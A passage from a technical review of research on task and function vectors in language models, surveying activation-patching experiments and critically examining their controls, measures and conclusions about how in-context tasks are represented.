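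*Single-Position Intervention Fails* argues that function vectors work only because they are averaged. In experiments on four models, patching one position transferred the task in 0% of trials, while patching several positions at about 30% of the model's depth transferred it in 96%. The paper proposes that the task information is spread over many positions and that averaging implicitly combines it. It predicts that vectors from a single demonstration should fail.

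One problem with this argument is that averaging the last token's activation over a thousand prompts can remove noise but can't add information that stays at other positions. Another is that in Todd's own comparison on GPT-J, the plain layer average raised accuracy on bare prompts only to 9.5%, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. Both are averages, so averaging alone can't explain the difference, and the choice of heads probably does. The paper's 0% may also reflect a different kind of transfer from Hendel's, since success depended on compatible token counts and the transfer seems to have carried over largely a template for the output.

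### More examples make a better donor

If the vector summarises the examples, a donor prompt with more examples should work better. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested this on three sizes of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and three of Qwen3. They repeated Hendel's procedure on 14 simple tasks, using donor prompts with 0 to 32 examples in a "Q: … A: …" format. They drew the donor's dummy query from the same dataset as the real queries and took the vector from the colon after "A", just before the answer.

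In Gemma 3, the vectors improved with more examples on 12 of the 14 tasks. Accuracy with the vector rose roughly in proportion to accuracy with the full prompt. This is good evidence that the vector encodes more than the answer format, since a few examples should be enough to establish the format.

The two exceptions were counting tasks. One asks how many of three words are colours ("snake, gold, indigo" gives "two"), and the other asks the same about fruit. The models learned both tasks from examples, and kept improving as the prompt grew. But in all three sizes of Gemma 3, even vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. On Qwen3, vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy on four tasks: two counting tasks, English-to-French translation and choosing the first of five words. Translation and choosing the first word hardly seem to need a running count,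 so difficulty with counting cannot be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, and that this process either doesn't fit into one activation or doesn't restart when the activation is inserted. A simpler possibility they consider is that overwriting the recipient's activation destroys something the early layers had computed. Function vectors allow a partial test of this, because adding a vector leaves the recipient's activation in place. The counting tasks remained difficult with function vectors too, which is evidence against overwriting being the only cause. This test doesn't cover Gemma 3, because Li and colleagues never got function vectors to work on it. They suspect that the model's normalisation and growing residual stream require a stronger vector, but they leave this for further work.

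### Most tokens contain the task but do not transfer it

Li and colleagues also recorded donor vectors at the other tokens of the format ("Q", the colon after it, the line break, and "A") and patched each into the same token of a bare prompt. On most tasks, accuracy stayed close to zero no matter how many examples the donor prompt had.

The task was still easy to detect at these tokens. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers (simple models that use weighted sums of an activation's entries) to identify the current task, and the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate at all the format tokens. Vocabulary could explain some of this accuracy, since a prompt full of countries is easy to tell from a prompt full of verbs. But accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that use the same words and differ only in what to do with them.

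An activation can identify the task without being able to make another run perform it. The tokens that do not transfer and the colon before the answer, which does, largely share the information that identifies the task. Li and colleagues tested this by training classifiers only on the tokens that do not transfer, then applying them to the colon. The classifiers identified the right task every time for most task types, and in about 75–80% of cases for operations on lists. The colon must therefore also contain something else that lets the model act on this information.

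Patching activations from the first colon into the final colon restored some accuracy on some tasks. A transfer between matching tokens may therefore fail because the recipient position doesn't use the patched activations, even though the donor activations contain useful information.

### Rules that need many examples

A single example, "China → Beijing", is nearly enough to identify the capital task, but many rules are harder to infer from one example. Zheng and colleagues had LLaMA-7B label strings of random letters as 0 if they had fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise. One example raised the model's accuracy on capitals from zero to 70%, but on string length it needed more than seven examples to pass 80%.

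When they patched the activation from the last position, as Hendel had done, transfer worked for capitals but failed for string length, where accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. They then patched the answer position of every example instead, using a recipient prompt with the same number of examples but different strings and random labels. Accuracy recovered when they copied over the middle layers' activations. The model computes the activation at a label after reading the string, so that activation can hold information about both the string and the label.

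The vector could still be just a record of each string's length and label. Zheng and colleagues tested this by finding the directions that encode string length and deleting them from the vectors. The deletion hurt accuracy in early layers but hardly affected it in the middle layers, where patching works best. They infer that the vectors hold a more abstract form of the rule by that point.

Using several vectors helps, but less than the paper's main claim implies. In the version with strings of only "a" and "b", accuracy was 78% with real examples, 61% with the averaged single vector, and 66% with distributed vectors, which are taken from all the answer positions. On a test that separates digits below five from the rest, the single vector did slightly better than the distributed vectors (62% against 60%), contrary to the paper's claim that distributed vectors did better on every task. The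 distributed method also uses many more activations than the single vector does.

The failure might have a more basic cause, which is that the model stores no separate rule before the query arrives. It could label a new string by comparing it with each example and copying the label of the most similar ones. A donor with a dummy query would then contain only the result for the dummy. Hendel and colleagues mention this method, called nearest-neighbour prediction, as one way in-context learning could in principle work. The patching results are compatible with it, but Zheng and colleagues do not test it directly.

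*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) predicts a failure and then tests for it. In its theory, derived for a simplified transformer with linear attention, an inserted task vector acts like a single example blended from all the real ones. A single example can only support a rank-one map, which is a matrix of the form W = u·wᵀ. The output of such a matrix is a multiple of u for every input.

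A rank-one map should therefore have trouble with tasks that run in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". To swap two vectors x and y, W must satisfy Wx = y and Wy = x. Since every output of W lies along u, x and y do too, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. A rank-one map can therefore swap the two vectors only if they are equal or exactly opposite. Experiments on Llama-7B fit this prediction. With a task vector, the model produced the right letter but could not choose correctly between upper and lower case.

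By the same argument, a vector couldn't work for the country-to-capital task if it had to supply the whole mapping, because the capitals of different countries don't all lie along one direction. It presumably works because the model's weights already link countries to their capitals, such as France to Paris, and the vector only has to trigger recall of those links.

### Tasks with several parts

Most of these experiments use short, tidy tasks. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built a much larger collection, QuiteAFew, with 3,096 tasks of 30 input-output pairs each. The tasks come from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chat models, and include rewriting sentences, classifying topics and analysing grammar. They tested Llama-3-8B with vectors from layer 15. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so a language model scored every response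 from 0 to 10, separately for format and correctness.

The results varied widely. With a vector, the model turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water", as the task required, and translated a sentence into French. But when asked to sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, it only repeated the words in different orders, and when asked to label the parts of speech in a sentence, it copied the sentence out. With real examples in the prompt, it attempted both of these tasks in the right form. Answers produced with vectors generally scored higher on format than on correctness, so the model often seems to have learned from the vector what kind of answer to give but not how to work it out.

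Tikhonov and colleagues consider two explanations. The vector may contain all the necessary information but also noise that obscures it, or it may lack information about part of the task. To investigate, they had the model read a description of a car and write its colour, city and model as JSON, a text format with named fields. In one condition they patched a single vector at the arrow before the output. In the other they patched a new vector before each word, taken from the matching position in another car's output. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

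| Next token | No patch | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow had almost no effect. The vectors at later positions worked, and they did not merely copy the donor's answer. In one case, the donor's colon came just before "green", but the recipient correctly wrote "red". The colon's vector seems to carry something like an instruction to fill in the colour, which is shared across prompts of the task but covers only one step of it.

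This favours missing information over noise as the explanation, at least for car descriptions. The comparison is uneven, however, because one condition intervenes once and the other intervenes immediately before every scored token. Tikhonov and colleagues don't report averaging the arrow's vector over many prompts, which would have tested the noise explanation directly. They also didn't run the JSON comparison on the thousands of other tasks, whose failures may have different causes, such as the fixed layer.

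Li and colleagues found the same pattern with chains of unrelated tasks, such as translating a word into French, naming the maker of a product and then giving an antonym. The vector from the colon before the answers helped with only the first answer. When they patched the comma before a later answer with the activation from the matching comma in the donor prompt, the next answer was right 20–46% of the time, depending on the model. When they used the colon's activation instead, it was right less than 1% of the time.

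Even so, failure of the extracted vector does not prove that a single vector cannot do a compound task. Todd and colleagues wanted GPT-J to read a list of countries and give the capital of the last one. The function vector extracted from examples of this task reached 15% accuracy. They then built a substitute out of simpler tasks:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

This vector reached 60%, compared with 32% for GPT-J given ten real examples. A single vector for the whole task could evidently work, but the usual extraction had not found it. The method is unreliable, though, as the equivalent sum for translating the last word into French scored 6%, below the extracted vector's 16%.

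### Differences between models

Early papers tested a few models, mostly from the GPT-J, LLaMA and Pythia families. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to up to 36 models from 14 families, with 11 tasks in translation, grammar and factual knowledge. For each model and task, it compared accuracy on prompts without examples, but with a vector, to accuracy on prompts with five examples.

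Task vectors recovered at least half of the five-example accuracy in 69% of the pairings, but at least 90% of it in only 35%. Function vectors with their original settings reached 90% in 20% of pairings. These figures are somewhat generous because Da Silva and colleagues took the best score over all layers.

In their most informative test, they checked whether function vectors fail only because the original settings don't suit new models. They varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and multiplied the vector by strengths from 0.5 to 64. With the best combination for each pairing, the share of pairings that reached the 90% mark rose from 20% to 52%. Poor settings therefore explain a large part of the failures, though taking the best of so many combinations on 50 test words must account for some of the gain. Ten heads suffice in GPT-J, but in Mistral-v0.3 7B the vector for capitals had no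 effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model.

How the experimenter picks and combines heads also matters. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* compares Todd's method with one of its own. On antonyms in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 57% with Todd's heads and summation, 76% with the new heads and the new construction, and 82%, the best result, with Todd's heads and the new construction. Neither way of choosing heads was consistently better across tasks, and in GPT-J the choice made no difference. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods vary widely in where and how they take the vector, and argues for a direct measure of a vector's quality. Until researchers agree on such a measure, a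 report that task vectors fail on a model usually means that one method of building them failed.

Da Silva and colleagues had less success finding causes in the models themselves. They compared the numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and context lengths, and found no pattern that accounts for the failures. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Further training to follow instructions helped function vectors on average but hurt task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues speculate that the amount and quality of training data play a role, but they could not train matched models to find out. They examined OLMo, an open model, at different stages of its training, but that test concerned how the model's predictions develop from layer to layer. This matters for another steering method and provides little evidence about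 donor transfer.

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) controlled the training, though only in very small models. They trained transformers from scratch on linear regression, where each prompt gives a series of inputs x and outputs wᵀx, and the hidden weights w are the task. A three-layer model learned to predict new outputs from the examples, but its task vector transferred only partly. Predictions made with the vector had an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions and somewhat less than 0.25 when the model was given the examples. The vectors were often weak and mixed with information about the query. In deeper models, the task seemed to spread across layers, and the vectors became less distinct.

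Yang and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for solving the task from a transferred vector alone. The new model was about as good as the old one at learning from examples, but its transferred vectors worked almost as well as the examples themselves. Ordinary training rewards correct answers whether or not the model stores the task in a single transferable vector, so two models can be equally good at a task but differ greatly in how well their vectors transfer. Whether this explains the differences between large model families is still untested.

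## What happens when the donor comes from a different task?

If a vector encodes a task, it should make a model do that task even when the prompt's examples call for another one. Hendel and colleagues tested this with three pairs of tasks that take the same inputs but need different answers. They kept examples of task A in the prompt and patched in a vector from task B at the final arrow token.

| Examples in the prompt (A) | Patched vector (B) | Does A without the patch | Does B with the patch |
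|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

For the input "a", the examples (task A) call for "b" and the vector (task B) calls for "A". Without the patch, the model can have given task B's answer at most 8%, 5% and 4% of the time, because the two tasks' answers hardly ever coincide. Testing the vector against conflicting examples gives better evidence than success on a bare prompt, where no other task competes with the vector. The layers above the patch could still attend to task A's examples, but the model's answers mostly did not follow them. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector to answer.

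They report no random, same-task or unrelated donors for this test, which matters most for the list tasks. LLaMA 30B gave the first item on 96% of prompts without examples. If the model in the conflict test has the same tendency, any patch that erased "last item" might have made it give the first item. Patching a last-item vector into a prompt with first-item examples would have ruled this out. The other two pairs are less open to this objection, because noise is unlikely to turn "go" into "going".

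A same-task donor would have shown how much patching alone lowers accuracy. Without one, it is hard to tell why the uppercase vector reached only 77%. Hendel and colleagues suggest that this is the usual loss from patching, perhaps made worse by the conflicting examples. They don't report how often the patched model still did task A. If most of the remaining 23% of outputs were next letters, the examples kept some influence, but if most were stray fragments, the patch had damaged the output.

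The result also limits the idea, from *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, that an inserted task vector works like a single example. In that paper's experiments, a vector without examples had similar accuracy to one real example on factual tasks (63.3% against 61.8%) but much higher accuracy on translation (62.1% against 43.3%). If the vector were just one more example, several examples of task A should outweigh it. It probably overrides them because the patch also deletes whatever information about task A the model had gathered at the arrow.

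### The donor's task or its output format

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* includes some of the controls that the conflict test lacked and covers many more pairs of tasks. It tests all 56 ordered pairs of eight tasks, replacing the activations at all the answer tokens of the examples. A transfer counts as successful if the model gives the correct answer for the donor's task.

In Llama-3.2-3B, patching uppercase activations into prompts that ask the model to repeat a word succeeded in 95% of 20 trials. Activations from a random source and noise of matching size both scored 0%, so disturbing the model's activations was not enough to produce the effect. The uppercase activations still scored 55% when their positions were shuffled, which suggests that the answer tokens carry much the same information.

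This pair was unusual. The average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, with only seven at 50% or more and 40 below 10%. One of the successes may not be a transfer of the task. Uppercase activations scored 100% in number-doubling prompts, but "5" has no capital form, so the model could presumably have been marked correct for copying its input.

The paper's explanation is that the activations carry a template for the output, such as one word or two words with a separator, and that transfer needs compatible templates. Putting activations from an uppercase task into the same task with a period added to each answer gave 0%. Changing the labels of a sentiment task from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad", which keeps the template, gave 95–100%.

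Transfer may have failed with the period simply because "CAT." is probably longer in tokens than "CAT". The recipient's own activation may then have remained at the period because there was no donor activation to replace it. The repetition tasks fit this explanation, since transfer worked for two repetitions and failed for three or more. Under either explanation, transfer between tasks can fail because their answers differ in form, even when the donor contains the task.

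The paper's 0% for single positions comes from the last token of the examples and the first token of the query, where the model mainly holds the input word. Hendel and colleagues patched a different position, the last token before the answer, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Kim's task types and pairings

From examples such as "Tim → basketball", a model can learn that the inputs are names and the outputs are sports, and also which sport Tim plays. Kim calls the first "schema" and the second "binding", and claims to have transferred them separately through different parts of the model.

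For the schema, Kim patches only the output of a late multilayer perceptron at the last token, at about 75–92% of the model's depth. The measure is the summed probability of words in a category, expressed as a share of what the examples achieve:

preservation = (P(patched) − P(baseline)) / (P(examples) − P(baseline))

On the name-to-sport task, with 100 trials for each of eight models, same-category donors preserved on average 113.8% of the effect of the examples, compared with 0.9% for different-category donors. The lowest same-category result was 89.2% (Falcon-7B) and the highest different-category result was 9.0% (Qwen2-7B), so the gap between donor types is far larger than the differences between models. Kim repeated the comparison on eight tasks in OPT-1.3B, where same-category donors raised the probability by 21 to 92 percentage points and different-category donors raised it by at most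 half a point.

These results rule out a purely generic effect. If the patch only made the model produce a noun, a donor from name-to-food prompts should have worked as well as one from name-to-sport prompts. But a donor from a different category also introduces a competing category, so the gap between the two donors reflects interference as well as the absence of the correct task.

The controls with random vectors come from a different experiment, in which Kim adds vectors to prompts without examples. In Llama-2-7B, the right vector raised the probability of the correct animal sound from 0.3% to 68.5%. A version built from a capital-to-country vector reached 0.5%, and one built with noise of equal length reached 2.4%. The right vector is B₁, the ordinary vector from four examples of the task, because the two As cancel in Kim's formula for it, A + (B₁ − A). The experiment is still useful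 as a same-task test, because a vector from four other examples of the task did almost as well (66.1%).

To test the pairings, Kim uses one context in which Tim plays basketball and another in which he plays tennis. The patch replaces the whole residual stream at the last token after layer 22 of OPT-1.3B, and succeeds if the model's first choice becomes "basketball". It succeeded in 62% of cases. Kim compares this with 100% for the schema, the share of trials in which a name-to-food donor shifted the output towards food words.

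### Is this a double dissociation?

Kim calls the pair of results a double dissociation. In neuropsychology, where the term comes from, researchers infer that two abilities are separable when one injury impairs the first and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. The equivalent here would be one patch that moves the schema but not the pairing, and another that moves the pairing but not the schema. Showing this requires four measurements, and Kim reports two of them.

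| Patch | Shift in category | Change of the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Late perceptron output | 100% of trials | Not reported |
| Whole residual stream, layer 22 | Not reported | 62% of trials |

The missing measurement in the top row is the more important one. Basketball and tennis are both sports, so a patch that changes one into the other leaves the total probability of sports words the same. That total can't show whether the late perceptrons also carry Tim's particular sport, so Kim's conclusion that they encode the type of task and not the pairing doesn't follow.

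In the bottom row, the donor and recipient both map names to sports, so the experiment could not have revealed a shift in category. A donor that maps to a different category would probably cause one, because the residual stream at layer 22 includes the outputs of the perceptrons up to that layer, so replacing it should also replace much of the schema.

The two percentages also cannot be compared with each other, because they use different standards. Any movement towards food words counts as a schema transfer, even if the top answer is still a sport, while a pairing transfer must change the model's first choice. The pairings might have scored far above 62% by the looser standard, and the schema might have scored below 100% by the stricter one.

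Layer 22 is also very late in a 24-layer model. When Variengien and Winsor patched late layers, the model gave the donor's answer. The same may have happened here, in which case the patch carried the word "basketball" but no link to Tim. A recipient prompt that asks about someone else could help test this. If the model still answers "basketball" when asked about Anna, the patch has transferred an answer. Patching earlier layers would also show whether the model represents anything like a pairing before it represents the answer.

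Kim also argues that models rely less on the schema when they already have strong expectations about the answer. Across 28 combinations of task and model, the correlation between prior probability and the schema measure was −0.596. The combinations reuse a small set of tasks and models, so they provide less evidence than 28 independent observations would.

The measure is also unstable. On letter-to-number mappings in OPT-1.3B, the gap between same-category and different-category donors reached 520% of the effect of the examples. Kim interprets values above 100% as a "purified" signal, but the paper also reports a gap of 65.3 percentage points for this task and model. If both figures describe the same experiment, the examples raised the probability by only about 13 points (65.3/5.2), and the ratio is large mainly because its denominator is small.

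Kim is also inconsistent about whether strong priors help or hinder pairings. One passage gives a success rate of 83.3% for high-prior tasks and 41.7% for low-prior ones, and a later passage reverses them. Strong priors could have both effects, since a strong prior for the correct answer should help the model give it, while a strong prior for the recipient's old answer should make that answer harder to override. But the same two numbers can't support both claims, and Kim's account of why factual overrides fail depends on the claim that strong priors hinder them.

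There is still good evidence that late perceptron outputs carry the type of answer, and that this depends on the donor's task. It is not yet known whether the model stores pairings separately.

### A test with exact predictions

Kim could measure only the category because "name to food" has no correct answer for a new name. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on Markov chains with known probabilities. Each chain has ten states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Gibson and colleagues drew K chains at random before training and kept them fixed. The transformer reads a sequence from one chain and predicts the next state.

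When K is small, the network learns to recognise which chain it is reading and recalls that chain's probabilities from its weights. Gibson and colleagues traced how a two-layer network does this. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(s(i−1), s(i))

The last perceptron then combines φ with the current state s(n) to predict the next one. They call φ a task vector because it identifies the chain. The current state reaches the perceptron separately, much as the word "Italy" stays in the recipient prompt when Hendel's vector supplies the task.

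To test this account, they recorded φ at every position of a donor sequence and used it to replace φ in a recipient sequence from another chain. They compared the output with ideal predictors, each of which infers the chain from one of the two sequences and takes the current state from the same sequence or the other. In the invented example below, the donor comes from chain A and ends in state 2, and the recipient comes from chain B and ends in state 5.

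| Chain | Current state | Likeliest next state | What this output would mean after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | The patch copied the donor's answer |
| A | 5 | 1 | The model applied the donor's task to the recipient's state |
| B | 5 | 9 | The patch had no effect |
| B | 2 | 4 | The patch moved only the current state |

The patched network behaved like the predictor in the second row, using the donor's chain with the recipient's current state. This result held in both directions and in networks trained on 64 and 128 chains. Output format can't explain it, because all the chains use the same ten states. One sentence in the appendix swaps the labels of two predictors, but the main text states the result clearly.

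The patch would produce the same output whether φ encodes which chain the donor came from or the donor sequence's pair frequencies, from which the last perceptron could compute the chain. To separate these possibilities, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read each kind of information from φ, and compared them with decoders for vectors designed to carry only one kind. When the number of chains was small enough for the size of the network, the chain's identity could be decoded better from φ than from a vector optimised for pair frequencies. φ was never better for decoding pair frequencies than a vector optimised for identity. It therefore seems to encode the task the network inferred, without a detailed record of the donor sequence.

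What the patch transfers depends on how the network was trained. With more than about 94 chains, the network first learns a method that also works on unfamiliar chains. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and averages what came next. The output of the second attention layer is then a forecast for the donor's current state, so a patch at the same place should copy the donor's answer (state 7 in the example). With up to roughly 7,000 chains, the network goes back to memorising if training continues long enough. The same patch could therefore transfer a task at one stage of training and an answer at another.

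Language models may differ between tasks in a similar way. Matching countries to capitals resembles the memorised chains, because the mapping is already in the weights. The model has no stored mapping to select when it has to work out the rule from the prompt, as with Zheng and colleagues' labels for string length.

### When another task's vector helps

In the conflict test, the model followed the other task's vector, and in Kim's test such a vector removed nearly all the benefit of the examples. By contrast, Tang, Lv and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering* that their method, CAST, improves a model's accuracy on one task with a vector from another.

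They select 20 questions from a source task and run the model on each question twice, once with worked examples (f) and once without (z). The vector is the average difference at the last token:

C = (1/20) Σ [h(fᵢ) − h(zᵢ)]

They add C at strength 1 to the last token of each target-task question, in a layer chosen on validation data. The main experiment uses Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, seven source tasks, five target tasks, and 500 test questions per target.

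| Target task | No vector | Worst source | Best source | Average of seven sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.4% | 81.2% | 83.8% | 82.0% |
| Financial Phrasebank (sentiment of financial news) | 78.4% | 80.2% | 86.4% | 82.7% |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 53.8% | 57.8% | 62.2% | 59.7% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 91.2% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| Social-i-QA (social situations) | 69.4% | 71.6% | 73.6% | 72.5% |

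All 35 combinations beat the model without a vector. Putting examples from the source tasks directly into the prompt helped less on average and sometimes hurt. One source task, MNLI, is about whether one sentence follows from another. With one way of choosing examples, MNLI examples lowered accuracy on financial sentiment to 69.6%, while the MNLI vector raised it to 80.2%. The vector is an average difference, so it presumably leaves out much of the distracting text in individual examples.

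If transfer depends on a shared skill, vectors from related tasks should work best, and some results suggest they do. ARC-Easy, which has easier questions of the same kind, was the best source for ARC-Challenge. The two multiple-choice sources, ARC-Easy and Commonsense-QA, were the best for MedMCQA. But vectors from school science questions improved financial sentiment classification more than vectors from movie-review sentiment did (86.4% against 84.0%). On SciQ, the choice of source changed the result by only 0.8 points, compared with an average gain of 3.5. With 500 questions and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so many of the differences between sources may be due to chance.

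The vector could instead convey how to answer, for instance that the model should immediately choose one of the listed options. The version of Llama without instruction training, which has more to learn about this, gained more, with its accuracy on financial sentiment rising from 37.8% to an average of 58.1%. In Qwen2.5-7B, random examples from any of the seven sources raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 84.8% to between 89.2% and 89.8%. This also looks like a benefit of seeing any questions answered. CAST averaged 91.5% on the same benchmark.

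Producing a valid answer letter can't fully explain the improvement. In one example from Tang and colleagues, the model was asked about the mass of 25 grams of salt mixed into 1,000 grams of water. It answered B (1,000 grams) without the vector and C (1,025 grams) with it, so both answers were valid letters. One selected example is weak evidence, but CAST also improved accuracy on tasks with longer answers. A vector from mathematics problems raised accuracy from 16.7% to 20.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 35.3% to 40.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Mathematics and programming might share a skill such as careful step-by-step work, or the vector might make the model write longer answers.

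Tang and colleagues attribute the gains to a direction that examples produce in every task. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot in which the differences between prompts with and without examples look nearly parallel across tasks. t-SNE does not preserve directions, so differences that look parallel in the plot may not be parallel in the model. Cosine similarities between the original difference vectors would test the claim properly.

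The accuracy figures are still compatible with their explanation. In the notation v = g + τ(t) + π(t, i), averaging over 20 prompts removes most of the prompt-specific term π and leaves g plus the source task's τ. If seven unrelated sources help about equally, most of the benefit probably comes from g, which they all share. The effect would then be generic, though it may still require a particular direction that random noise would not provide.

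Tang and colleagues don't report results for a random vector or for the target task's own vector. A random vector of equal length would show whether the direction matters. The target's own vector would show how much more the right task contributes. Shih and colleagues could estimate this for function vectors because they compared the correct task's vector with other tasks' vectors at equal length. Adding g and the source's τ separately would test the shared direction directly.

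It would also help to count invalid answers separately from wrong choices. If CAST mainly helped the model give a valid answer, its gains should shrink once the scoring forces the model to choose among the listed options.

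## Does the vector survive a change of wording, format, language or modality?

In most of the tests so far, donors and recipients for the same task also shared a template. Hendel's prompts all put an arrow between input and output, and Li's all used "Q: … A: …". A vector that works between two such prompts may therefore carry a general instruction to give an antonym, or something narrower and tied to the template, such as giving an antonym as one English word after an arrow.

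Other-task donors in the same template remove only part of this doubt. Let f stand for the form of a prompt (its wording, format, language or modality), and add two terms to the earlier formula:

v(t, f, i) = g + τ(t) + φ(f) + ω(t, f) + π(t, f, i)

Here φ(f) is what all prompts of one form share, and ω(t, f) is what is specific to one task in one form. Same-task and other-task donors of the same form both contain φ(f), so it cancels when we compare them. But ω(t, f) doesn't cancel, and the experimenter can't tell it apart from τ(t).

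A donor that presents the same task in another form, f′, can separate them, because it contains τ(t) but not ω(t, f). If it works as well as a donor in the recipient's own form, τ(t) is probably responsible. Failure is harder to interpret, because the vector may have no form-independent part, or φ(f′) may hide that part by pushing the model towards the wrong kind of output. The wrong answers can help distinguish these cases. If the recipient needs an English word and the model produces a French one or an opening bracket, the vector has probably transferred the donor's form as well as the task.

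### New wordings for the same task

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks. The antonym templates include "The opposite of hot is", "antonym(hot) =", "What is the antonym of hot?" and "Antonym relation: hot maps to". Nadaf tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. In each model, Nadaf applied vectors from every template to the other seven, which makes 56 pairs per task and 4,032 across all tasks and models.

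Nadaf computed these "function vectors" differently from Todd, who summed the outputs of attention heads. For each template, Nadaf averaged the last token's residual stream over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. The table shows accuracy in the Llama model without instruction training, on the nine tasks where vectors worked at all reliably in their own template.

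| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Synonym | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Country to capital | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Colour of an object | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Uppercase | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| First letter | 35.7% | 34.0% |

Changing the template caused an average loss of only about four percentage points. Transfer between templates of a similar style (42.4%) was no better than transfer between templates of different styles (43.8%), such as from a question to something that looks like code.

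Vectors that failed in new templates had usually also been weak in the template they came from. Across donor templates, a vector's accuracy in its own template and its accuracy in others had a correlation of 0.80–0.93, depending on the model. An experimenter who reports only the cross-template score could therefore mistake a weak vector for one that works only in its own template.

This test is limited because every template names its task. If the recipient prompt already contains the instruction to give an antonym, the vector doesn't have to supply it. Nadaf's subtraction may even remove the task from the vector, leaving only what the examples add, because the prompts with and without examples both name the task. Tang and colleagues built their CAST vectors in much the same way, and those vectors improved accuracy on tasks they did not come from.

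Nadaf's vectors might therefore carry little more than an instruction to answer immediately. For most tasks, an answer counts as correct only if it appears in the first five tokens, so a model that continues "The capital of France is" with a remark about the city's size would be marked wrong. The vectors also worked best on tasks that the model could already do without them (correlations of 0.72–0.87). Inserting a past-tense vector into "The opposite of hot is" would test this explanation, but the cross-template comparison uses only donors from the same task.

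Nadaf also found that similarity between vectors hardly predicts transfer, so measuring it is a poor substitute for testing transfer directly. The task alone accounted for 40–58% of the variance in cross-template accuracy, and the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors added at most 1.1 percentage points. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports that transfer across tasks correlated at 0.31 with the similarity of activations and at −0.05 with the surface similarity of the tasks.

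The paper's title refers to a comparison with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which words rank highest there. In ten of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the answer could not be found with the lens in the unsteered model. The most striking case is capitals in the Llama model, where steering reached 88% accuracy but at most 5.6% of answers were among the lens's top ten tokens at any layer. That maximum comes from layer 32, the last one, where the lens should give the model's ordinary output. It's hard to believe that a model of this size so rarely ranks answers like "Paris" among the ten most likely words after prompts like "The capital of France is". A scoring problem, such as a missing space before the answer, seems at least as likely.

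### Instructions, examples and images

A prompt can also describe a task instead of giving examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from both kinds of prompt on 50 of the datasets that Todd and colleagues used. They had a large Llama model write the instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals", and kept the five that worked best for each task.

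Todd's method of choosing heads requires a prompt that hides the task. Shuffling does this for examples but not for instructions, so Davidson and colleagues replaced the instructions with meaningless token sequences, snippets of Wikipedia text, or instructions for other tasks, all matched for length and for the probability the model assigned them. They then chose the 20 heads whose average outputs did the most to restore the correct answer.

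In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. These queries contained neither instructions nor examples, so only the vector specified the task. The same vectors did poorly on prompts with shuffled examples, where vectors derived from examples work well, so transfer also depends on the form of the recipient prompt.

The top 20 heads found with instructions mostly differed from the top 20 found with examples. The two sets shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. An overlap of four is still about ten times what chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from an 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average.

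Davidson and colleagues tested whether the heads are interchangeable by combining heads chosen using one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, with activations recorded on the other. Both combinations did worse than vectors whose heads and activations came from the same kind of prompt. In most cases, accuracy fell less with instruction heads and example activations than with example heads and instruction activations. Unrelated heads gave no benefit, so the remaining accuracy depended on the choice of heads. Learning from instructions seems to use heads that also play some part in learning from examples, while the heads that matter most for examples are less useful for instructions.

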